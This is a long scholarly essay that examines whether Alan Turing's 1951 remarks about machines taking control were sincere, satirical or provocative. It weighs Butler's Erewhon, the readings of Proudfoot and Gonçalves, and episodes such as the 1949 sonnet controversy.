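The professor argues that machines will come to dominate us gradually, without a revolt. People already depend on machines to stay alive, he says, and many spend their days feeding and tending them, so the servants are becoming the masters. Machines compete for human attention, and people build more of the better ones, so machines improve even if they want nothing. He expects machines to treat us fairly well, as we treat our domestic animals, because they will need us. But he cannot bear the thought that his descendants will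 be inferior to things people made, so he calls for an immediate end to mechanical progress and the destruction of every improvement of the last three hundred years.

Another Erewhonian writer replies that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A man digging with a spade has in effect lengthened his forearm, and on this view a better machine makes people more capable instead of threatening them. The Erewhonians find the professor more convincing. After a long quarrel over whether to spare a kind of mangle used by washerwomen, they abolish everything invented in the previous 271 years.

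Proudfoot quotes the call for an immediate end to mechanical progress as something Butler wrote, and adds that he was "of course, ridiculing opponents of the machine age". The plot of *Erewhon* gives her some support, because the people who destroy the machines look foolish, especially when they argue about the mangle. Butler also ended up closer to the professor's critic than to the professor. In his preface to the revised edition of 1901, he recalled that the reply about limbs began as a separate newspaper article, and that this way of looking at machines eventually led him to a theory of his own that he believed to be "quite sound".

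But Butler said that he was satirising a work of theology, and he did not mention opponents of machines. He wrote to Charles Darwin on 11 May 1872, soon after the novel came out, because some critics thought he had been laughing at the theory of evolution. He said he was sorry they thought so and had never meant to laugh at it. He called the idea that machines were about to supplant the human race "obviously absurd", and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He then put it in the novel to show how easily someone with a little ingenuity could make an absurd proposition sound plausible. The work he was satirising was the *Analogy of Religion*, a defence of Christianity that the theologian Joseph Butler had published in 1736.

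Butler told Darwin that he had hidden this target because the book already contained as much heresy as it could bear, because an explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and because people think more for themselves about something enigmatic. In the June 1872 preface to the second edition, he called the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and said he was surprised that no reviewer had guessed which book they were aimed at, but he still would not name it. Gonçalves also calls the "Book of the Machines" a satire of Darwin's theory, an interpretation that Butler rejected in both the letter and the preface.

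Butler may have told Darwin that the idea was a mere joke partly because he was apologising to him. He gave a different account in 1880 in *Unconscious Memory*, which spends two chapters on how he came to write the "Book of the Machines". In passages that Gonçalves quotes, Butler recalled asking himself whether life might be only a very complicated mechanism. Kittens think a shoelace is alive because they do not understand what makes it jump, he wrote, and perhaps we make the same mistake about one another. If so, he asked, why should machines not become complicated enough to count as living, especially when "we were certainly doing our best to make them so"? He sounds as if he was pursuing a real puzzle. By then, however, he had fallen out with Darwin and had his own reasons to present his early ideas as serious.

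Readers have also disagreed about the 1863 letter. According to *darwin among the machines*, a page on Joost Rekveld's website, the historian of technology Lewis Mumford thought its closing call to destroy all machines was the only part not to take entirely seriously.

The evidence does not justify Proudfoot's "of course". In 1872 Butler said he was satirising bad arguments from analogy, and by 1880 he was describing the possibility of living machines as a question he had wondered about. The Erewhonians who destroy their machines are comic because a clever book has fooled them.

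Butler's letter to Darwin could also support the mocking reading. If Butler thought the takeover theory was absurd, Turing may have cited him to show that he agreed. But Butler's joke was that a clever writer can make nonsense plausible by analogy, and much of Turing's own case for thinking machines depended on analogies with children, brains and evolution. If Turing had meant to invoke that joke, he would have given his audience a reason to distrust the rest of his talk.

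### What citing *Erewhon* signals

Proudfoot argues in her 2018 post that Turing signalled that his words were ironic by citing Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. She gives the sentence about pigs and rats as an example of this irony. But Turing cited the novel in the "Heretical Theory" talk, and the sentence about pigs and rats is from the May 1951 broadcast. Turing never mentions Butler in the broadcast, so its listeners would not have had that signal.

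In the "Heretical Theory" talk, a signal that Turing was joking would at least be in the right place, since the sentence about machines taking control ends with the name of the novel, which is also the last word of the talk. Many of his listeners probably knew what sort of book it was. George Orwell had discussed it in a BBC broadcast for schools in 1945, and Gonçalves notes that Orwell regarded it as a satire on Victorian England. Ending the talk with the name of a comic novel was lighthearted, and it may well have made listeners smile.

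But people often cite satires in earnest. Someone who says that a government's files are becoming like those in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is using a satire to make a serious complaint. Trethowan had already used *Erewhon* like this in his letter to *The Times* in 1949. Proudfoot writes that Turing mentioned *Erewhon* "approvingly", but Turing expressed no opinion of it. He said only that machines would take control "in the way that is mentioned" there.

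Taken literally, those words refer to a mechanism that would explain why cleverer machines would end up in charge, a step missing from Turing's argument. The professor argues that people come to depend on their machines until they can no longer do without them. If Turing had this in mind, he was using the novel as a reference, much as he had in the bibliography of his 1950 paper, and he was not predicting anything like the newspapers' monster. Proudfoot is right that Turing's picture was calmer than the newspapers', but Turing could still have meant it seriously.

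Turing may have been thinking only of the general idea of machines in charge, and have forgotten how the professor thought it would happen, though he had known *Erewhon* for a long time. His mother, whom Gonçalves quotes, recalled that he was particularly fond of it in his late teens, and wrote that it "possibly set him to think" about building an intelligent machine. She was guessing, after his death, and did not report him saying so. If she was right, Turing spent years trying to realize part of an idea that Butler had called absurd. He would then have had a personal reason to end a talk about intelligent machines with *Erewhon*, whether or not he was joking.

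He also had a friend who could have told him what Butler meant. P. N. Furbank, whom Turing later chose as his literary executor, published a study of Butler in 1948, the year they met. According to Gonçalves, the study discusses the passages in *Unconscious Memory* about whether machines could be alive, and explains that Butler came to see mind in all matter. Nobody has found a record of Turing and Furbank talking about this, but Turing could easily have learned that Butler's machines were more than a joke at the expense of people who feared them.

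### Whether slow progress proved him right

In her 2018 post, Proudfoot also defended Turing's forecasts. She noted that in 1951 he had called the prospect of machines superseding us "remote", and that in 1952 he had said it would be "at least 100 years" before a computer passed his test. Given how little progress AI had made since then, she saw no reason to doubt him. She compared AI with space travel, which nobody calls a catastrophic risk just because future astronauts might bring back incurable diseases from distant solar systems. She concluded that the time to plan for either a dystopia or a utopia was far off, "if it ever comes at all".

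This makes Turing sound more reassuring than he was, because it leaves out the rest of his phrase, "but not astronomically remote". Proudfoot had quoted most of those words in 2015.

She also left out his 1950 forecast about the imitation game, which had already failed. Copeland describes a competition at Dartmouth College in January 2000 in which judges talked to people and computers one at a time. They mistook people for computers ten times, and never mistook a computer for a person. The 1952 estimate was for a harder test, a match with "no questions barred". When Newman asked about it, Turing replied that it would take at least a century, so until 2052 or later.

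Progress later sped up, and in 2024 Gonçalves argued that machines could now pass the test. He pointed to transformers, the kind of neural network behind systems such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text and can seem human to ordinary people in conversation. He thinks that Turing meant the imitation game as a thought experiment and that transformers demonstrate what it was supposed to show, so he did not base his claim on a new experiment with judges. In *We are already living in one of the futures*, a news report about Gonçalves's article, Arantes (2025) wrote that any user of ChatGPT or its Chinese rival DeepSeek knows that machines have passed the test.

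So Turing's 1950 prediction was too optimistic, and his 1952 prediction was too cautious if these conversations count as a match with no questions barred. Proudfoot's argument that slow progress had vindicated him held for less than ten years.

None of this settles whether he was making fun of the fear, which depends on how likely and how distant he thought the danger was when he spoke. If progress had stayed slow, his estimate would have looked wise, but he could have given it either to calm people down or because he thought it was correct. If he had thought the danger negligible, he would have had good reason to laugh at people who worried about it, but the contrast he drew with rats suggests that he took it more seriously.

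## The case that it was satire aimed at intellectuals

Gonçalves agrees with Proudfoot that Turing was making fun of somebody, but thinks his main target was intellectuals who "might sacrifice independent thought to maintain their power", rather than ordinary people who had read alarming newspapers. On this reading, Turing hoped that machines would surpass these intellectuals and turn them into ordinary people. Work that had counted as intellectual would then count as mechanical, as copying and adding up already did.

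Gonçalves reads Turing's predictions as satire, or "irony with a point", and wants readers neither to take them literally nor to dismiss them as mockery. To explain why Turing chose irony, he draws on John V. Price's study of the philosopher David Hume. Price argued that irony let Hume keep working among people who found his ideas strange and shocking. Gonçalves thinks Turing was in much the same position.

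Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's work every year from 1947 to 1951. This is his main evidence, and it would mean that the remark about intellectuals in the "Heretical Theory" talk was more than a passing joke.

### Masters and servants

On 20 February 1947, Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), the computer he had designed for the National Physical Laboratory. He expected it to do the work of about 10,000 "computers", which then meant people who calculated by hand. He divided the people who would work with the machine into its masters, who would write its programs, and its servants, who would feed it punched cards, repair it and gather its data, and so "take the place of limbs".

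Turing predicted that the machine would eventually take over both jobs. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. For example, a device that followed curves could do the work of the "girls" who read values off graphs and punched them on cards. The masters could be replaced too, because once any technique became routine, somebody could write a program for the computer to do it. But Turing said the masters might refuse to give up their jobs. They would then surround their work with mystery and make excuses, "couched in well chosen gibberish", whenever they heard "any dangerous suggestions". He thought this reaction was "a very real danger".

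Gonçalves connects this with a public argument three months earlier. After Mountbatten's speech about an electronic brain, Hartree wrote to *The Times* that computers could do only what people instructed them to do. Sir Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, then wrote in support. He said that much of the brain is an unconscious automatic machine, and that this was the only part "we may aspire to imitate". He added that the new machines would increase the need for thought rather than replace it. In his view, machines might do a clerk's work but never a thinker's. Turing refused to exempt thinkers, and Gonçalves believes he had some of his own audience in mind.

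The gibberish remark is good evidence of satire, because it is funny and accuses educated people of disguising self-interest as expertise. But Turing's "masters" were the people who would program the ACE, a narrower group than Gonçalves's powerful intellectuals, and Turing was one of them. He had also just told his audience that the machine would need "a great number of mathematicians" to prepare problems for it, so he agreed with Darwin that it would create work for thinkers in the short run.

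Gonçalves seems to misread two of the phrases. He takes the "dangerous suggestions" to be ones the machines might make, but in context they are more naturally read as people's proposals for automating the masters' work. He also writes that the "real danger" for Turing was that machines would displace the lower classes of workers and not the higher ones, but Turing used that phrase for the masters' obstruction. Successful obstruction would have protected the masters while the servants lost their jobs, but Turing did not say that this unfairness was what worried him.

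Later in the lecture, Turing said that the people building computers intended, at first, "to treat them as slaves", giving them only jobs that the user fully understood. He asked whether it always had to be like that. Gonçalves calls this a plea to liberate the machines. Turing's own answer was about programming. He imagined a machine that modified its own instructions until they had changed "out of all recognition" and yet still did useful work, perhaps more efficiently than before. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his master but had added much more. The master in this comparison is a schoolteacher, so it doesn't imply a revolt.

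The lecture also suggests a modest, literal meaning for machines taking control. The masters decide how the computer will do its work, so a computer that took over their job would be directing itself. Turing predicted this without any sign of irony, in the same paragraph as the joke about gibberish. A machine that writes its own programs is far from one that governs people, but he could evidently make a serious prediction while mocking the people who would resist it.

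The historian Jon Agar made a related political point in *The Government Machine*, his 2003 book about the mechanization of British government. According to Penguin Random House's summary, people had long depicted the Civil Service as a general-purpose machine with civil servants as its parts, and Agar considers the modern computer "the apotheosis of the civil servant". A review of the book adds that, in Agar's view, this picture shaped people's idea of what a computer was and could do.

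According to *Bureaucracy, Technology, and Class Interests* (2020), a blog post about Agar's book, senior civil servants often saw earlier office mechanization as natural, because it reinforced the division between their own thinking and the clerks' work of carrying it out. But Agar, whom Gonçalves quotes, wrote that Turing blurred the separation between "order givers and order followers" and recast the computer as "a direct threat to generalist 'masters'", meaning administrators who governed without specialist training.

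Agar shows why a senior official might have found Turing's idea threatening, but this doesn't establish that Turing wanted to threaten officials. The masters in his lecture were specialists, and he did not mention administrators when he described them. He worked in a government laboratory under a director who had publicly disagreed with him, so he could have had officials in mind as well, but that is a guess.

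### What intellectuals had to lose

Turing returned to the subject in "Intelligent Machinery", his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, where he listed five objections to the possibility of intelligent machines. The first, (a), was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. The second, (b), was a religious belief that trying to build such machines would be "a sort of Promethean irreverence". In Greek myth, the gods punished Prometheus for stealing fire from them and giving it to human beings.

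Gonçalves points out that the first objection is about whether anything could rival us, and the second is about whether it would be right to build it. He finds the same division in 1951, when the May broadcast dealt with the possibility that something might surpass us and the "Heretical Theory" talk dealt with the consequences of building it. This close match makes the two takeover passages look like parts of an argument Turing had been developing for years.

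Turing did not try very hard to refute either objection. He wrote that they did not really need refuting because they were "purely emotional", and that little anyone could say was likely to prevail, "though the actual production of the machines would probably have some effect". The last remark is a dry joke, but he also seems to have meant it as a practical observation.

Gonçalves emphasises the phrase "they have more to lose", which Turing wrote about intellectuals in objection (a). But the first half of the same sentence reads, "This occurs as much amongst intellectual people as amongst others". Turing was therefore saying that intellectuals were as unwilling as everyone else to admit the possibility of a rival, not more so, and giving a reason why education had not made them more willing. He added that those who admit the possibility "all agree that its realization would be very disagreeable".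 If he meant "all" literally, he included himself, which is hard to reconcile with the view that he was looking forward to it.

By 1950 Turing had become more pointed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he reversed the order of the objections and named them the "theological" objection and the "heads in the sand" objection. He connected both with the wish to believe that humans are superior. This wish, he wrote, was "likely to be quite strong in intellectual people", because they value thinking more highly than other people do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it.

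This passage does single out intellectuals, but for their vanity in wanting to believe that what they are good at makes human beings special. Turing didn't mention their jobs or their power over others there. In 1947 he had accused a group of mathematicians of being ready to protect their jobs, but had said nothing about human superiority. Gonçalves combines the two accusations to describe a class of people who cling to a false belief because it keeps them powerful. Turing may well have thought this of them, but he never put it that way.

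His reply to the theological objection was just as irreverent. He wrote that people who build thinking machines would no more usurp God's power of creating souls than parents do when they have children. They would only be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". In an earlier article in Portuguese, *Para roubar o fogo dos deuses*, Gonçalves (2022) suggests that Turing's remark about seeking consolation in the transmigration of souls continues this joke, with human souls moving into the machines. That seems plausible, since Turing had described machines as homes for souls only a few lines earlier. But the targets of the joke are religious believers and frightened people in general, whether or not they are intellectuals.

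### The joke about jobs

Of the two takeover passages, only the one in the "Heretical Theory" talk mentions intellectuals, so much of Gonçalves's case depends on how the joke in that passage works. Turing began with religious opponents like those of Galileo, whom the Church tried for teaching that the Earth moves round the Sun. He then added intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. This was already unkind, because intellectuals like to think they would have sided with Galileo, and Turing put them next to his persecutors and gave them a less dignified motive.

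Turing then appeared to reassure the intellectuals that they were probably mistaken, because there would be "plenty to do". But the work would be trying to keep their intelligence up to the standard set by the machines. In one version of the text, they would also have to work out what the machines were saying. The reassurance is worse than the original fear, because people who had made a living by explaining difficult things to others would spend their days as struggling pupils.

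The joke is aimed at the intellectuals, at least at first, but Turing was one of them. He held a university post, and the Royal Society elected him a fellow in March 1951. In a single sentence he moved from what the intellectuals would have to do to how quickly machines would "outstrip our feeble powers". "Our" includes Turing, his audience and presumably everyone else. If the panel of *The '51 Society* was listening, its members could have taken the first part as a dig at them and the second as a remark about the human race.

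The joke also depends on the forecast. Turing said that the intellectuals would have plenty to do, "for it seems probable" that machines would soon overtake us once they began to think. The prediction is his reason for saying they would stay busy, and without it the joke has no point, because nobody would struggle to keep up with a less intelligent machine. He could have invented the prediction for the joke, but he hardly needed to, because he had spent years arguing that machines could match human beings.

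Turing had also changed his mind about jobs, or at least his emphasis. In his 1947 account, the masters were right to think that the machine might replace them. In the "Heretical Theory" talk, the intellectuals were probably wrong to fear for their jobs, but they would lose their position as the cleverest. This supports Gonçalves's claim that Turing imagined machines making intellectuals ordinary more than it supports the idea that he wanted to see them displaced.

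### Machines that people would bring up

Gonçalves also thinks Turing hoped that his "child machines", the learning machines he proposed to educate, would help spread power through society. Each machine would learn from its own experience instead of from "a gigantic database of collective human experiences", and its teacher would be a person, not a state or a large corporation. Gonçalves does not set out every step, but the idea seems to be that if many people brought up their own intelligent machines, an educated few could no longer use their intelligence to stay in charge.

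He has some evidence for the domestic part of this picture. Newman's 1955 obituary of Turing recalled him imagining proud owners who would say "My machine", instead of "My little boy", had said "such a funny thing this morning". Turing joked in the 1950 paper that nobody could send a machine to school without the other children making "excessive fun of it". He had written more seriously in his 1948 report that "the isolated man does not develop any intellectual power", and that people need contact with others while they learn. Turing clearly thought a learning machine would grow up in human company.

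None of these remarks mentions power. The one about owners is a joke about doting parents, which Newman reported after Turing's death, and it is weak evidence of a political programme. In the 1947 lecture, Turing also described a very different arrangement, in which not everyone interested in large calculations would need a computer, because they could control a distant one by telephone line with equipment that cost a few hundred pounds at most. He was talking about calculation, not child machines, but the passage shows that he was quite happy for many people to share one central computer and did not ask who would own it.

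Gonçalves admits that Turing "avoided addressing issues explicitly", but says he left clues that become revealing when collected. Historians often have to work this way, but it makes it hard to tell a hope Turing concealed from one he never had. Gonçalves quotes no sentence in which Turing says he wants power to be more widely shared.

Gonçalves also cites Turing's statement in the 1950 paper that certain possibilities belonged to the near future "rather than Utopian dreams". He accepts that Turing was calling his project realistic, but thinks the word "Utopian" shows that Turing had a better society in mind. The phrase is weak evidence for this because, as Gonçalves notes, people have used "utopian" to mean "unrealistic" since very early in the word's history.

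Gonçalves's view of the future Turing described has changed, too. In his doctoral thesis (2020), he wrote that it might be seen as "a dystopia just as much as a utopia". Two years later, in the Portuguese article, he argued that Turing saw machines as a species with the potential to enlighten all of humanity, even against our wishes. He narrowed the emphasis to powerful intellectuals in 2023. The thesis was vaguer, but it fits the end of the "Heretical Theory" talk better, because Turing did not say there whether life under the machines would be good or bad.

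Turing's statement that the machines would take control is the hardest part to fit into this hopeful picture, because ordinary people would then not have control either. Gonçalves describes the machines Turing envisioned as having "limited agency in the world" and working mostly as intellectual and educational tools. This fairly describes the child machine in the 1950 paper, which might not even have had eyes, but a tool with limited agency does not take control of anything. Gonçalves could reply that Turing meant control of the work that intellectuals do, as in the 1947 lecture. Turing's reference to *Erewhon* is evidence against this reading, since in the novel the whole population, including washerwomen, supposedly has to fear the machines.

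Gonçalves ended his 2023 article by doubting whether Turing's hope was realistic, because the power of machine intelligence "seems increasingly concentrated in the hands of a few". A year later, he wrote that current systems do learn from experience, without preprogramming or special tricks. But his list of unsolved problems still included "equitable distribution of benefits", according to LNCC, the Brazilian computing laboratory where he is a researcher. On his account, Turing's learning machines now exist, but power has not become more widely distributed. If Turing expected both, he was a poor political forecaster, but we can't infer from this outcome whether he did.

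### A sort of scientific Shelley

Gonçalves relies on a phrase from Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester and one of Turing's main public opponents, for his portrait of Turing as a radical. In a June 1949 lecture, Jefferson complained that the idea of thinking machines "lends itself to certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and eroded religious beliefs that supported good conduct. He also objected to the views of "the physicists and mathematicians", whom, according to Gonçalves, he saw as invaders of a field that belonged to physicians. Turing therefore faced at least one eminent intellectual who was defending both the social order and his profession's territory.

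In December 1954, six months after Turing's death, Jefferson wrote to Turing's mother, Sara. He described Turing as unworldly, childlike and "so non-conformist to the general pattern", and said that his genius flared "because he had never quite grown up". He added, "He was, I suppose, a sort of scientific Shelley."

Jefferson presumably meant Percy Bysshe Shelley (1792–1822), the Romantic poet, who once described himself in a hotel register as a lover of mankind, a democrat and an atheist. Shelley's verse drama *Prometheus Unbound* (1820) changes the ending of the Greek myth. Prometheus escapes from the god Jupiter, who stands for order and power, and begins a revolution without bloodshed. Gonçalves sees a similar revolution in the future Turing described, with machines using learning and reason to confront the ruling intellectuals peacefully. He thinks the comparison was more accurate than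 Jefferson realised.

Jefferson's comparison of Turing to Shelley is valuable evidence of how Turing struck a colleague, but it reveals very little about what Turing meant in 1951. The comparison is attractive partly because Turing had used the word "Promethean" himself, but he attributed it to religious objectors, and Gonçalves cites nothing he said about Shelley. The lines Gonçalves quotes from Jefferson's letter don't mention machines or politics. They go straight from Turing's never having grown up to Shelley, so Jefferson may have been thinking mainly of a brilliant and unconventional man who died young. He was also trying to comfort a bereaved mother, so he may not have been trying to describe Turing's philosophy precisely.

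Gonçalves links Turing with Percy Shelley rather than with Percy's wife Mary, who wrote *Frankenstein*. Some of Turing's critics have invoked Frankenstein, including Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Manchester, who wrote in 1952 of the "paradoxical Frankenstein nature of the machine-mind". Gonçalves has a good answer, which is that Frankenstein abandoned his creature without protection or education, whereas most of Turing's plan for a child machine was about bringing it up. Turing also told his radio audience that he hoped nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies. This distinguishes Turing from Frankenstein, but a plan to teach a machine carefully doesn't show that he was a revolutionary.

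### Intellectuals or the whole species

Gonçalves's reading fits the May 1951 broadcast least well. Turing began the broadcast by disagreeing with scientists who were contemptuous of the man in the street, so he was prepared to side against educated opinion. But he then said that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", and compared the danger from machines with being superseded by the pig or the rat, so the humiliation he described applied to everyone, not only to intellectuals.

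Gonçalves quotes the passage in full and says that Turing was questioning our sense of superiority over other species. But he concludes that Turing meant the humiliating lesson less for the human race as a whole than for "chauvinists of all kinds, especially intellectuals in dominant positions". He finds examples of other kinds of chauvinist in the 1950 paper. Turing compared people who generalise from too little evidence with English children who decide "that it is silly to learn French". He also wrote that a man and a machine would find it difficult to be friendly in the way that two white men or two black men can be, which Gonçalves reads as irony about race.

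If a chauvinist is anyone who believes that humans are superior to animals and machines, as the broader description has it, then most of Turing's listeners were chauvinists and the target is again nearly all of humanity. That would bring Gonçalves close to Proudfoot, who thinks Turing's humour taught people that they are not exceptional. If the target is only powerful intellectuals, his reading is more distinctive, but it fits the "Heretical Theory" talk much better than the broadcast. Turing could also have aimed at everybody and expected intellectuals to mind most, since his 1950 remark was that most people like to believe in human superiority and that intellectuals hold the belief more strongly than others.

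Scholars have published little criticism of the satire reading. Gonçalves made it a chapter of his book *The Turing Test Argument*, which Law reviewed warmly in a journal of the British Society for the History of Science (*Bernardo Gonçalves, The Turing Test Argument*, 2024). Law thought the book's most important contribution was perhaps its account of Turing's debates with Hartree, Jefferson and Polanyi. According to that account, Turing emphasised learning to answer Hartree, who saw computers as calculating engines. He brought in poetry because Jefferson had demanded creative ability, and open-ended conversation because Polanyi doubted that machines could formalise human knowledge.

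This supports Gonçalves's reading a little, because it shows that Turing wrote with particular intellectuals in mind. But philosophers and scientists often answer particular opponents without satirising them. Law's favourable review describes the chapter's portraits of Turing, including the scientific Shelley, but does not discuss whether the takeover passages are satire, so it is not evidence that they are.

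Even if Gonçalves is right that Turing was mocking intellectuals, Turing may have meant what he said, since people can mock others for refusing to face a prospect they believe in themselves. Gonçalves thinks Turing "genuinely believed" that the machines were possible and hoped that they would surpass his opponents, but he does not ask separately whether Turing expected them to take control. His argument about intellectuals therefore leaves open whether Turing meant that prediction.

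Gonçalves is less convincing about why Turing joked. He calls Turing's humour "a sophisticated defensive tactic", a way for an eccentric and rebellious man to criticise society without exposing himself too much. But Turing wrote in 1950 that no useful purpose was served by concealing his beliefs about machines, and his jokes often exposed him more. Hodges remarked, for example, that it was not very tactful of Turing to tell a room full of mathematicians that some of them would resort to gibberish.

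## The case that he spoke to provoke

On the last of the four readings, Turing may have enjoyed the trouble his jokes caused him, and he cared more about unsettling his audience than about whether machines would ever take control. No scholar seems to have argued for this reading as fully as Proudfoot and Gonçalves have for theirs. The evidence comes from the way Turing framed his talks, a friend's account of why he wrote the 1950 paper, and the people he annoyed.

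### Calling his own theory a heresy

For the talk, Turing reused the title of his 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", and added "A Heretical Theory". Even the original title was a tease, because in ordinary English a machine was something without intelligence. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) quotes a dictionary of the time in which "machine" could also mean a person who acts merely from habit, "without intelligence". In *Alan Turing and the Turing Test*, Hodges (2008) writes that Turing "always relished the paradox" in the phrase "Intelligent Machinery".

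Turing opened the talk by attacking the belief that no machine can think for you. He called it a commonplace that people usually accept without question, and soon called it a slogan.

By calling his theory heretical, Turing told his audience, before he had offered any argument, that people would oppose him because he had contradicted a doctrine. This was convenient for him, because any objection would seem to confirm his prediction, and anyone who objected risked sounding like an inquisitor. When he brought up Galileo in the last paragraph, his listeners already knew that Galileo had been right about the Earth.

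Turing had already used Galileo in the 1950 paper, where he recalled that people in Galileo's time had quoted the Bible against Copernicus, including a verse in which the sun stands still. He thought the argument looked futile now but had made a quite different impression when people knew less. In a footnote to the same discussion, he solemnly considered whether one view of the soul was heretical, and cited Thomas Aquinas.

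Turing did face a kind of orthodoxy. Gonçalves (2022) points out in *Can machines think?* that Hartree, Jefferson and Polanyi were all professors and fellows of the Royal Society when they argued with him in 1949, while he was a Reader, one rank below. They could also be fierce, as when Hartree told the *Daily Telegraph* in November 1946 that the recent fashion for decrying human reason was "a path which leads straight to Nazism".

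But Hartree wrote in his 1949 book on computers that it might be possible to build electronic equipment that would "think for itself", and he called the question stimulating and exciting. He denied only that the machines built or planned so far could do it. Turing knew this, because he quoted the passage in his 1950 paper. By calling the theory heretical, Turing therefore made at least one of his opponents sound more closed-minded than he was, which is what one would expect if Turing wanted to provoke.

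Calling the theory heretical does not suggest that Turing disbelieved it. A heretic holds the forbidden belief, and Galileo would be an odd model for a man who said shocking things only for effect. However, the theory in the title is that machines can think, and Turing spent nearly all of the talk on it. He offered the takeover as a consequence to consider "for the sake of argument". He could have firmly believed that machines can think while being much less sure that they would take control.

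Turing did not present himself as a heretic in the May 1951 broadcast. Gonçalves suggests that the BBC series may have limited his choice of title. Near the beginning, though, Turing quoted a mathematician who had told him that people commonly say these machines are not brains, "but you and I know that they are". The quotation also made his view sound forbidden, as if experts held it but kept it from the public.

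The producer of the series, Theophilus Gregory, probably did not encourage Turing to be provocative. Gregory was a former Methodist minister who had become a Catholic, and Jones thinks that his interest in philosophy and theology explains why the Third Programme broadcast so much about computers. Wilkes told Jones that Gregory gave him no briefing and asked only for changes in how he pronounced certain words. If Gregory treated all five speakers like this, Turing chose to be provocative on his own.

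### Gandy's word for the 1950 paper

Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, was Turing's friend and his only doctoral student. In a 1996 essay, Gandy wrote that Turing had intended "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" less as "a penetrating contribution to philosophy" than "as propaganda". Turing wrote it quickly and with enjoyment, unlike his mathematical papers. Gandy remembered him reading passages aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". Copeland quotes this in his introduction to Turing's paper.

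As Gandy explained it, Turing's "propaganda" was a campaign for something he believed, though the word can suggest that a propagandist does not care what is true. Gandy said that Turing thought the time had come for philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to take seriously "the fact that" computers were capable of intelligent behaviour, and that he was trying to persuade them of it.

Turing came close to admitting the campaign. Towards the end of the 1950 paper, he compared the mind to an atomic pile and then to an onion peeled in search of a centre. He then wrote that the two paragraphs making these comparisons were not convincing arguments but "recitations tending to produce belief". Gonçalves takes this as a sign that Turing was actively engaged in propaganda. If so, Turing was unusually open about it, because he told readers which passages to discount. He added that the only really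 satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then trying the experiment.

The giggling is harder to interpret, since Gandy did not say which passages set it off. Many in the paper could have, including the one about the machine that other children would tease at school. People often laugh when they read their own jokes aloud, and they usually still believe what the jokes are about. The American AI pioneer Marvin Minsky went further than Gandy and called the imitation game itself "a joke, sort of". According to Gonçalves, Minsky meant that Turing had suggested the game as one way to evaluate a machine, and had never intended it to decide whether a machine was really intelligent. Minsky did not say that Turing was joking about intelligent machines.

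Some of what Gandy said plausibly applies to the 1951 talks, which came only a year or so after Turing wrote the paper and covered much of the same ground. Their audiences were less expert, so he had more reason to persuade and less opportunity to argue rigorously. Jones noticed that Turing wrote more freely about machines "thinking" in the broadcast than in the paper, and thought the informality of radio had encouraged him.

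But Gandy was describing a paper in which Turing did not predict that machines would take control. The purpose Gandy gave for the propaganda did not include machines ruling over people. Anyone who uses his testimony to explain the takeover passages has to show how those passages would have served that purpose.

### The sonnet affair

Two years before the talks, Turing made a remark to a newspaper that people at the time interpreted in several ways. The remark is a useful test of how to read him because his later writing shows fairly clearly how much of it he meant.

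Jefferson gave his lecture against thinking machines, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", in London on 9 June 1949. He said that nobody should agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He said a machine could not feel "grief when its valves fuse", enjoy flattery, or be charmed by sex. He also joked about the mechanical tortoise that Grey Walter had proposed building. He conceded that it might fool a credulous person, but imagined that a real tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

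*The Times* reported the lecture the next day, and one of its reporters asked the computing laboratory at Manchester for a reply, which Turing gave. He said that what people had seen so far was "only a foretaste of what is to come". It might take years to settle down to the new possibilities, but he saw no field that machines could not enter, and he did not think "you can even draw the line about sonnets". He added that the comparison was slightly unfair, since a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine".

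Jefferson had assumed that if a machine's poem did not move people, the machine would be at fault, but Turing joked that people might be the wrong readers.

He also told the reporter that the university wanted to find out how far the machine could think for itself. Hodges writes on The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook that this was "in no way the official purpose" of the laboratory, and was at odds with anything Newman or Williams would have said. Turing had not sought out the newspaper, but when it asked, he spoke for the university in a way that his colleagues would not have.

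Trethowan, whose appeal to "responsible scientists" appeared on 14 June, clearly thought that Turing meant what he said. On 25 June, the *British Medical Journal* printed Jefferson's lecture with an editorial that got Turing's initials wrong, repeated the remark about sonnets and added, "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously". This seems to be the first published guess that Turing was joking about machines, and the writer gave no evidence for it.

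Newman, who had brought Turing to Manchester, tried to calm things down in the same issue. He wrote that the first question was whether machines could imitate anything that deserved the name of thought and, if so, how much, rather than whether they could imitate every kind of thought, including the poetic kind. He thought mathematics was the most promising place to start. His wife described the note as an attempt to "clear things up".

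Turing persisted in his 1950 paper, where he quoted Jefferson's demand and then imagined a machine answering questions about a sonnet it had written. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. Gonçalves observes that this was exactly the sonnet-writing machine that the editorial had told doctors not to take too seriously. Turing left out the idea, which may have been only a quip, that another machine would be the sonnet's best reader.

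So Turing had provoked people with a sincere claim, and had added a joke that he may not have meant. The *British Medical Journal* mistakenly treated the two as one remark. Readers of the takeover passages could easily do the same, because Turing again mixed jokes with predictions. But the comparison gives the sincere reading only limited support, because he defended the claim about sonnets in 1950 but published nothing later in defence of the prediction that machines would take control.

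The affair may also explain why Turing ended the "Heretical Theory" talk with *Erewhon*. Trethowan had mentioned the novel as a warning in his letter, and Gonçalves reports that the *British Medical Journal*'s editorial did the same. Gonçalves sees Turing's own references to Butler in 1950 and 1951 as an ironic response. On this view, Turing's opponents had said that his work would lead to Butler's machines, and he replied, in effect, that it would, which was likely to annoy them.

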